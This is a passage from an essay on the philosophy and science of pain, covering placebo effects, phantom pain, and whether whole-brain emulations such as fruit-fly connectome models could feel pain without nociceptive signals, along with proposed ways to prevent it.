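Klein avoids the problem in another way, by treating pain as a command, which can't be true or false. If pain in a phantom toe described damage to the toe, the description would be false, because there is no toe. Fulkerson compares the command to a general's standing order to protect a bridge, which remains in force whether or not anyone is attacking. Such an order can still be pointless, so Klein can say that something has gone wrong in phantom pain.

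Some philosophers think people *can* be mistaken about being in pain. *Pain, Placebo, and Cognitive Penetration* (Shevlin and Friesen, 2021) discusses "dental fear", in which patients seem to feel pain although the relevant nerves are dead, missing or numb. David Rosenthal thinks these patients are mistaken about their own experience, perhaps taking their fear and the vibration of the drill for pain.

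If Rosenthal is right, a sincere report of pain isn't conclusive, so reports from people under hypnosis or attached to sham stimulators are weaker evidence. If every sincere report counts as pain, dental fear may be a case of pain without a nociceptive signal, which the strong thesis requires. Someone would still have to check that no neighbouring nerve was carrying a signal.

### Whether belief changes the pain itself

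Shevlin and Friesen are mainly interested in cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs and desires on experience itself. They give the example of two tennis fans who disagree about whether a serve touched the net. The fans may have seen the same thing and judged it differently, but if each fan's loyalty changed what they saw, that would be cognitive penetration.

They focus on a strict form of it, in which the belief has to change the experience quickly and not by shifting the person's attention. The change also has to make sense given what the person believes. Worrying about a deadline might bring on a migraine that makes someone see bright lights, but this doesn't count, because the lights have nothing to do with the deadline.

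They think some placebo effects meet this standard. They describe a study in which patients who had just had chest surgery needed a 50% higher dose of painkiller if they didn't know when they were receiving it. They acknowledge that conditioning explains some placebo effects. They argue that others change the pain itself, rather than the report or judgement of it, mainly because naloxone can block placebo relief and there is evidence that expectations alter activity in the spinal cord.

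The drug and spinal results make it unlikely that beliefs change only what people report, but they are weaker evidence against the explanation that beliefs reduce pain by shifting attention. Someone who believes a painkiller is working may stop monitoring the wound, and attention might affect the spinal cord through the same descending pathway. So beliefs probably change pain itself in some cases, but it is uncertain whether they do so without a shift in attention.

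*Telling the Truth about Pain* argues that our concept of pain should reflect such effects and that people learn to feel relief partly by talking to clinicians.

Shevlin and Friesen suggest that belief might affect pain more than vision because pain is supposed to make people act, while vision is supposed to match the world. A belief that distorts vision interferes with its purpose, but pain has served its purpose and can fade once someone believes they have acted, for example by taking a pill. Shevlin and Friesen think hunger might work similarly, and mention patients with amnesia who ate several lunches in a row because they had forgotten the earlier ones.

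They call this idea highly speculative, and it has some gaps. It doesn't explain nocebo effects, in which pain gets worse although the person hasn't failed to act. And if pain exists to make people protect a sprained ankle, believing in a splint should relieve the pain more than believing in a painkiller, which does nothing to protect the ankle.

The experiment proposed earlier could test this. In it, two groups expect equally strong heat, but only one thinks their skin is at special risk. Experimenters could create this difference by telling the other group that a plain cream protects the skin without making the heat feel milder.

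### Systems with no living body

The theories disagree about whether something without a living body could be in pain.

| What makes an estimate painful | Could a system with no living body be in pain? |
|---|---|
| It drives learning and protective action | Yes, if the right kind of control signal is enough |
| It is part of the joint activity of nerves, hormones and immune cells | No, unless something else can do the same work |
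| It concerns conditions the system must regulate to survive | Only if the system has something of its own to regulate |
| It commands the protection of a body part | Perhaps, if the system represents a body and accepts commands to protect it |

On Klein's theory, a "yes" would still leave open whether the pain hurt. His account of phantom limbs implies that the protected body part doesn't have to exist, but he also says the commands come from the body, and it isn't clear what would issue them if there were no body at all.

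For the theories based on regulation, whether a brain emulation could feel pain depends largely on whether simulated regulation counts as real regulation. A computer that simulates a calculator really does add, but one that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet. If pain is like addition, any system that carries out the right process could have it, whereas if it is like wetness, a simulation would only represent it. Seymour's theory fits the comparison with addition because it defines pain by what the signal does. Kiverstein and colleagues' theory could fit either comparison, because it explains regulation as minimising prediction error, which software can do, but also says that pain consists of activity in a body's own systems.

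A robot would be an intermediate case. It might have a battery to keep charged and joints to protect, but no metabolism or living cells. It would meet the requirement for feeling if that requirement is having conditions to maintain in order to keep working, but not if it is being alive.

Human evidence can't settle whether a brain could feel pain with no body to regulate, because everyone who has ever reported pain has had a living body. Even people with completely severed spinal cords still have a brain that receives signals from the head and hormones from the blood, and helps control their breathing and heartbeat.

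## Could an emulated brain feel pain with no pain signal?

A whole-brain emulation would be software built from a scan of a brain, with no living body to cut or burn. If pain is the brain's estimate of threat, the copied brain might go on making that estimate, and so feel pain, without receiving any pain signal.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The aim of brain emulation, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, is a model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a real brain. A chatbot can produce the words "my foot hurts", but an emulation would have to produce them through the same processes as the person it copies.

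According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation needs a map of the connections between neurons, an accurate model of the neurons' activity, some way for the connections to change with experience, and certain other cells and chemical influences such as hormones. No existing model has all of these. The closest attempt at human scale, at Fudan University in 2024, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. But the researchers had to guess the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have.

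Fruit flies are the most advanced case, because researchers have a complete map of a fly's neurons and their connections, called a connectome. In 2024 Philip Shiu and others used a connectome to build a working model of the fly brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the model was simple. Every neuron had the same settings, and the researchers set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of contacts between the two neurons by a constant they found by trial and error. Even so, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

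In March 2026, Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated fly body. Futurism describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The company claims this is the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours, and it hopes to emulate a mouse and eventually a human. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports two limits. The original scan covered only the brain, so the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. The model's connections also never change, so the fly can't form long-term memories, and it can't learn to expect harm either.

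In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a version by Alex Wormuth that plays the shooting game Doom. Whenever the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment.

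The program sends this punishment straight to cells involved in learning, bypassing anything a fly would use to detect an injury, so the model gets a teaching signal without a nociceptive one. That is a very crude version of what Seymour thinks pain is, though few people would say two stimulated cells amount to pain. The signal may not teach the model much. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, it alters nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre, but Wormuth warns there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer. An earlier version failed tests of conditioning.

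Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains aren't conscious, in reply to people online who worried that programmers were torturing a virtual fly. He adds that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The version that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained so heavily on one song that it can't play others, and it makes little use of visual input. Other projects rely mostly on a separate program that learns the game. A connectome also leaves out the exact strength and timing of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron.

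These are good reasons to deny that anyone has copied a fly. They are less conclusive about consciousness, since nobody knows how accurate a copy must be to feel something. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the games make him uneasy. He worries that people who disrespect a copied fly may later disrespect a copied cat or baby.

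### Proposals for leaving the pain out

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the principle is that people should treat an emulation as they would treat the real animal unless they have evidence that the two differ. Without such evidence, pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be as wrong as pinching a real mouse's tail.

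In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain".

Leaving out the pain signals could mean two things. It could mean leaving out whatever brain activity makes up the pain itself, which would prevent the pain, but nobody knows which activity that is. It could also mean leaving out the signals from nociceptors, which would be easy but, on the strong thesis, might not prevent the pain.

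Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider the more drastic measure of developing an emulation with a "disabled pain center" from the start. In their example, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Disabling her pain center might reduce her suffering, but they think it would probably also impair her ability to function, which would be bad for Emma and for anyone hoping to benefit from capable emulations. The measure is also hard to carry out, because the company would have to disable areas such as the insula and the cingulate cortex, which have many other functions.

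The same two philosophers had earlier proposed a broader strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. "Access" means knowing roughly what a digital system experiences. Developers would secure this access by creating an advanced system only if a normal human brain could in principle turn into that system by small steps, without any change in how the brain functions.

Saad and Bradley base this condition on a thought experiment. Suppose scientists replace a person's neurons with equivalent chips, a few at a time, while the person looks at a red apple. If the finished chip brain saw green instead, the experience would have to change at some point in the series. Scientists could then switch between two neighbouring versions of the brain, and the apple would change between red and green. But the brain would function the same way throughout, so the person would keep saying that nothing had changed.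 Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a large difference, and conclude that the chip brain's experiences, if it has any, are much like the original's.

Once developers had this access, they would monitor the system for states that accompany suffering in people and prevent it from entering them. They could shield it from unpleasant stimuli or change how it processes them. Under the basic strategy, they could not remove a pain centre, because the result would no longer function like a normal brain. By the same reasoning, they might not be allowed to delete the nociceptors. Saad and Bradley consider relaxing this rule, for example to allow an artificial form of pain asymbolia, in which emulations would feel pain but not mind it.

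### The argument in four premises

The argument that an emulation might hurt without a pain signal has four premises:

1. The emulation copies the donor's generative model.
2. In a brain that has experiences, the pain it feels is that model's posterior.
3. The posterior can indicate pain when no nociceptive signal arrives.
4. The emulation can have experiences.

If all four premises are true, an emulation could be in pain even if no nociceptive signal ever reaches it. This argument is a reconstruction, not a published claim. Pain researchers have defended versions of the second and third premises without applying them to emulations, and Bradley and Saad's concerns about emulations don't rely on predictive processing.

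The first premise isn't true of any current model. A brain may store its expectations in details that a connectome leaves out. Mineault notes that a fly's wiring varies little between individuals and largely determines what its brain does, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. A wiring diagram could therefore capture much of a fly's behaviour, while a diagram of a person's brain might not show whether that person expects their back to hurt.

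An inaccurate copy wouldn't necessarily be safer. Büchel and colleagues suggest that the body's opioids help set the precision of predictions. If they are right, an emulation with the donor's wiring but no opioids might give an expectation of pain much more or much less weight than the donor did. Live Science reports Sandberg's warning that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. Some people develop pain after a stroke damages the brain, so scanning errors might conceivably cause pain that the donor never had.

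The second premise is the strong thesis, but most of the evidence from cues, placebos and nocebos supports only the weak one. Part of the argument can hold even without the strong thesis. In Melzack's patient with a broken spinal cord, bursts of activity in the thalamus may have caused the pain without any inference, and an accurate copy of his brain would include the bursting cells. Even someone who thinks predictive processing is entirely wrong would therefore have reason to worry that the copy would feel pain.

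People with torn-out nerve roots or completely severed spinal cords provide the best evidence for the third premise, although abnormal firing in the spinal cord or brain could also explain their pain. The nerve blocks that Vaso and colleagues gave to amputees suggest that expectation alone often isn't enough to produce pain.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. The premise is false if pain requires a living body, as some theories hold. Saad and Bradley's thought experiment doesn't establish the premise, because it shows only what an emulation's experiences would be like if it had any.

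Sandberg told Live Science that researchers may need to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. He expects the answers to be philosophically relevant. They would be limited evidence about consciousness, though, because an accurate emulation would answer as its donor would have, whether or not it felt anything. They would be more useful for testing the other premises. If an emulation with no pain inputs complained that its foot was burning, that would show that a copied brain can produce all the usual signs of pain without a signal from the foot, even if nobody could tell whether the emulation felt pain.

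### A missing signal is different from a signal of safety

The formula for combining expectation and signal shows why leaving out the pain signals might not prevent pain. Suppose a donor has had severe pain in one foot for years and expects a pain of 70 out of 100, with an SD of 10. A second donor expects a pain of 5, with the same SD. Their emulations inherit these expectations.

| Pain the donor expected | Signal from the foot | Resulting pain |
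|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 70 |
| 70 | "No damage" (0, with an SD of 5) | 14 |
| 5 | None | 5 |
| 5 | "No damage" (0, with an SD of 5) | 1 |

With no signal, the formula has nothing to average with the expectation, so the pain stays at the expected 70. A "no damage" signal would reduce it to 14. The signal's precision is 1/25, four times the expectation's 1/100, so the expectation gets only a fifth of the weight. If the signal keeps arriving and each estimate becomes the next expectation, the pain falls to about 8 after the second signal and below 2 after the tenth.

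This toy model assumes the strong thesis and treats pain as a single number and expectation as fixed. Real expectations depend on circumstances. Most people who are resting comfortably expect almost no pain, so a typical donor would be much more like the second donor. The model also assumes that becoming an emulation doesn't change what the brain expects. Waking up without a body might be alarming enough to raise the expectation of pain, or so unlike any earlier experience that old expectations no longer apply.

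The model also leaves out causal inference, which could reduce the pain almost to zero immediately. But if the brain inferred from the mismatch that the nerve was broken, the pain would stay at 70.

Most importantly, the model assumes that the brain gives a missing signal no weight. This assumption is not obviously right, because a healthy nociceptor also sends few or no impulses when nothing is harming the tissue. If one programmer deletes the nociceptors from an emulation and another keeps them but fixes their output at zero, the neurons in the spinal cord receive no input from them in either case. The difference between a pain of 70 and a pain of 14 must therefore come from how the emulated brain interprets the lack of input.

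The human evidence on this is mixed. The amputees' brains apparently took a newly silenced nerve as a sign of safety, but people whose nerves tore out of the spinal cord years ago are often in pain. Damage to the cord may explain the difference, or the brain may at first treat a nerve's silence as evidence of safety, then learn over weeks or months that the nerve is dead. If so, deleting an emulation's nociceptors might relieve its pain only temporarily. This is speculative, but it means that a virtual painkiller might pass a short test and still fail later.

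### Four ways to prevent the pain

The table shows what the theory predicts for an emulation of the first donor, who expects a pain of 70.

| Intervention | Predicted pain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the nociceptors | 70 if the brain treats the nerve as missing, 14 or less if it treats it as quiet | Nobody knows in advance which it will do |
| Clamp the nociceptors to a safe value | 14 at first, then falling | The brain may stop trusting the signal |
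| Lower the expectation to 5 | 5 with no signal | Nobody knows how a brain stores the expectation |
| Monitor the brain | 70 until someone acts | The available measures may miss this kind of pain |

Clamping the signal looks better than deleting it, but only if the brain treats the signal as reliable. A real nerve's silence is evidence that a foot is safe partly because the nerve responds when something does press on the foot. If a nociceptor stays silent even when the emulation drops a virtual brick on its toes, the brain has good reason to infer that the nerve is dead. Designers might therefore do better to simulate a healthy body that never gets hurt, with nerves that respond normally to firm pressure or warmth. Input from the other senses would have to be consistent with that body, because if the emulation could see its hand in a fire, a signal that the hand was unharmed might have little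 influence on what the brain inferred.

Someone whose nociceptors never signal damage would fail to notice injuries, much like a person with congenital insensitivity to pain. This may matter less in a virtual world where the designers can undo any damage. An emulation that controlled a robot would need some other way to detect that it was breaking the robot's arm.

Changing the expectation addresses the problem more directly, but making it vaguer wouldn't help without a signal. If the donor's SD rises from 10 to 50 and no signal arrives, the formula still gives a pain of 70, because even a very weak expectation gets all the weight when there is nothing to weigh it against. With the "no damage" signal, the same change would reduce the pain from 14 to less than 1. So a drug or program that weakens expectations might work well alongside a "no damage" signal but do nothing without one.

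To help an emulation with no input, designers would have to lower the pain it expects. They could try to persuade it that it is safe, as therapists do with chronic pain patients. It would be right to believe that nothing could hurt its foot, but the same knowledge often fails to relieve amputees. Editing the brain directly might be more reliable, but nobody knows where to make the change, because researchers have only inferred people's priors from models and behaviour. Lowering the expectation also wouldn't prevent pain from a real signal. A signal of 60 with an SD of 10 would still produce a pain of about 33 in an emulation that expected 5.

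Bradley and Saad would object morally to some of these changes. They consider it brainwashing when Emma's makers alter her beliefs and goals without her knowledge, mainly for the makers' benefit. Relieving pain is a much better reason to change someone's beliefs than making them obedient, and designers could first ask a human emulation for permission. An emulation already in severe pain might be unable to give it freely.

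Monitoring doesn't reduce pain by itself, and it is useful only if there is a reliable sign that pain is present. Researchers could read the activity of every neuron in an emulation, which they can't do with a patient in a scanner, but they would still need to know which activity indicates pain. The neurologic pain signature is a poor choice for detecting pain that comes entirely from expectation, because cues didn't change it. Relying on activity in the supposed pain regions could cause false alarms, since scans showed such activity in people who have never felt pain.

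Bradley and Saad add that Emma would spend much of her training in states well outside the normal human range, where human neuroscience might be little help in judging whether she suffered. They also note that a company would have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than the suffering itself. For example, if an emulation's complaints were the main warning sign, the company could train it not to complain.

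Under the formula, combining the methods is safer than relying on one. Designers could choose donors who expect little pain, give the emulation a convincing and uninjured virtual body, and listen to what it says. Only deleting the nociceptors would be a gamble, though a fairly safe one if the donor expected a pain of 5.

Researchers could also test these predictions far more precisely in emulations than in people. They could save one emulation's state and start it three times, deleting its nociceptors in the first run, fixing their activity at zero in the second, and connecting a realistic healthy body in the third. All three copies would begin with identical memories and expectations, so any difference in what they reported would come from the inputs. The runs would have to last long enough to show whether any pain relief wears off.

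If the fourth premise is true, this experiment could hurt the copies. A cautious researcher would start with a donor who expected little pain and let each copy end its own run. A copy's request to stop would be a good reason to end the run, even though the copy might be wrong about many things.

### Whose brain gets copied

An emulation of a human adult would inherit the donor's whole history of pain. According to Live Science, the scan would probably destroy the original brain, which would make the procedure resemble assisted suicide. So many of the first volunteers might be people who are already dying, and some may have been in pain for months. If predictive-processing accounts are right, that history would make them among the worst donors. Screening could help, but it would exclude some of the people with the most reason to want emulation.

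Combining donors might not solve this. Many of Emma's initial settings are averages across thousands of brains, but averaging people's neurons wouldn't necessarily average their expectations, because a brain doesn't store an expectation as one number in one place. If nine donors expect a pain of 5 and one expects 70, their average is 11.5, but Emma might expect something quite different. Bradley and Saad suppose that Emma's early states would be disordered, closer to dreaming or psychosis than to ordinary thought. If so, she might expect almost any level of pain.

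An emulated animal couldn't tell anyone what it felt. Researchers could still look for behaviour that real animals show when in pain, such as guarding a leg or giving up food to avoid something, and under Sandberg's principle of analogy they should take that behaviour seriously. They would also have more control over the donor's history than with a human. The formalin experiment suggests that even a few minutes of pain can leave a trace, so a laboratory could choose to copy a rat that had never been used in a painful experiment.

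Current fly models copy a real fly's connections but not their learned strengths, so they probably preserve very little of what that fly had learned to expect. Any expectation of harm would have to come from the wiring that flies share. Eon's fly couldn't add to it because its connections never change, whereas Wormuth's program changes connections whenever the player takes damage. If either model felt pain, which seems very unlikely, inherited wiring would explain it better than the original fly's experiences.

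The theory is least helpful for a system that has never had pain input. If the system has no expectation about pain and receives no signal, both weights in the formula are zero. The result is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the formula predicts neither pain nor its absence.

Evidence from people who never had pain input, or never had it from one limb, mildly suggests that a brain that has never had such input is less likely to produce pain on its own. An emulation of someone with congenital insensitivity to pain might be the safest human emulation to build. But naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reportedly let one such person feel pain, and a change to the emulation's simulated opioids might do the same.

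A system could also start with no history of pain and acquire one. Bradley and Saad imagine that Emma's makers use painful stimuli to discourage unwanted behaviour. An emulation trained this way would learn to expect pain even if its donors never had, and disconnecting the stimuli before its release wouldn't remove what it had learned.
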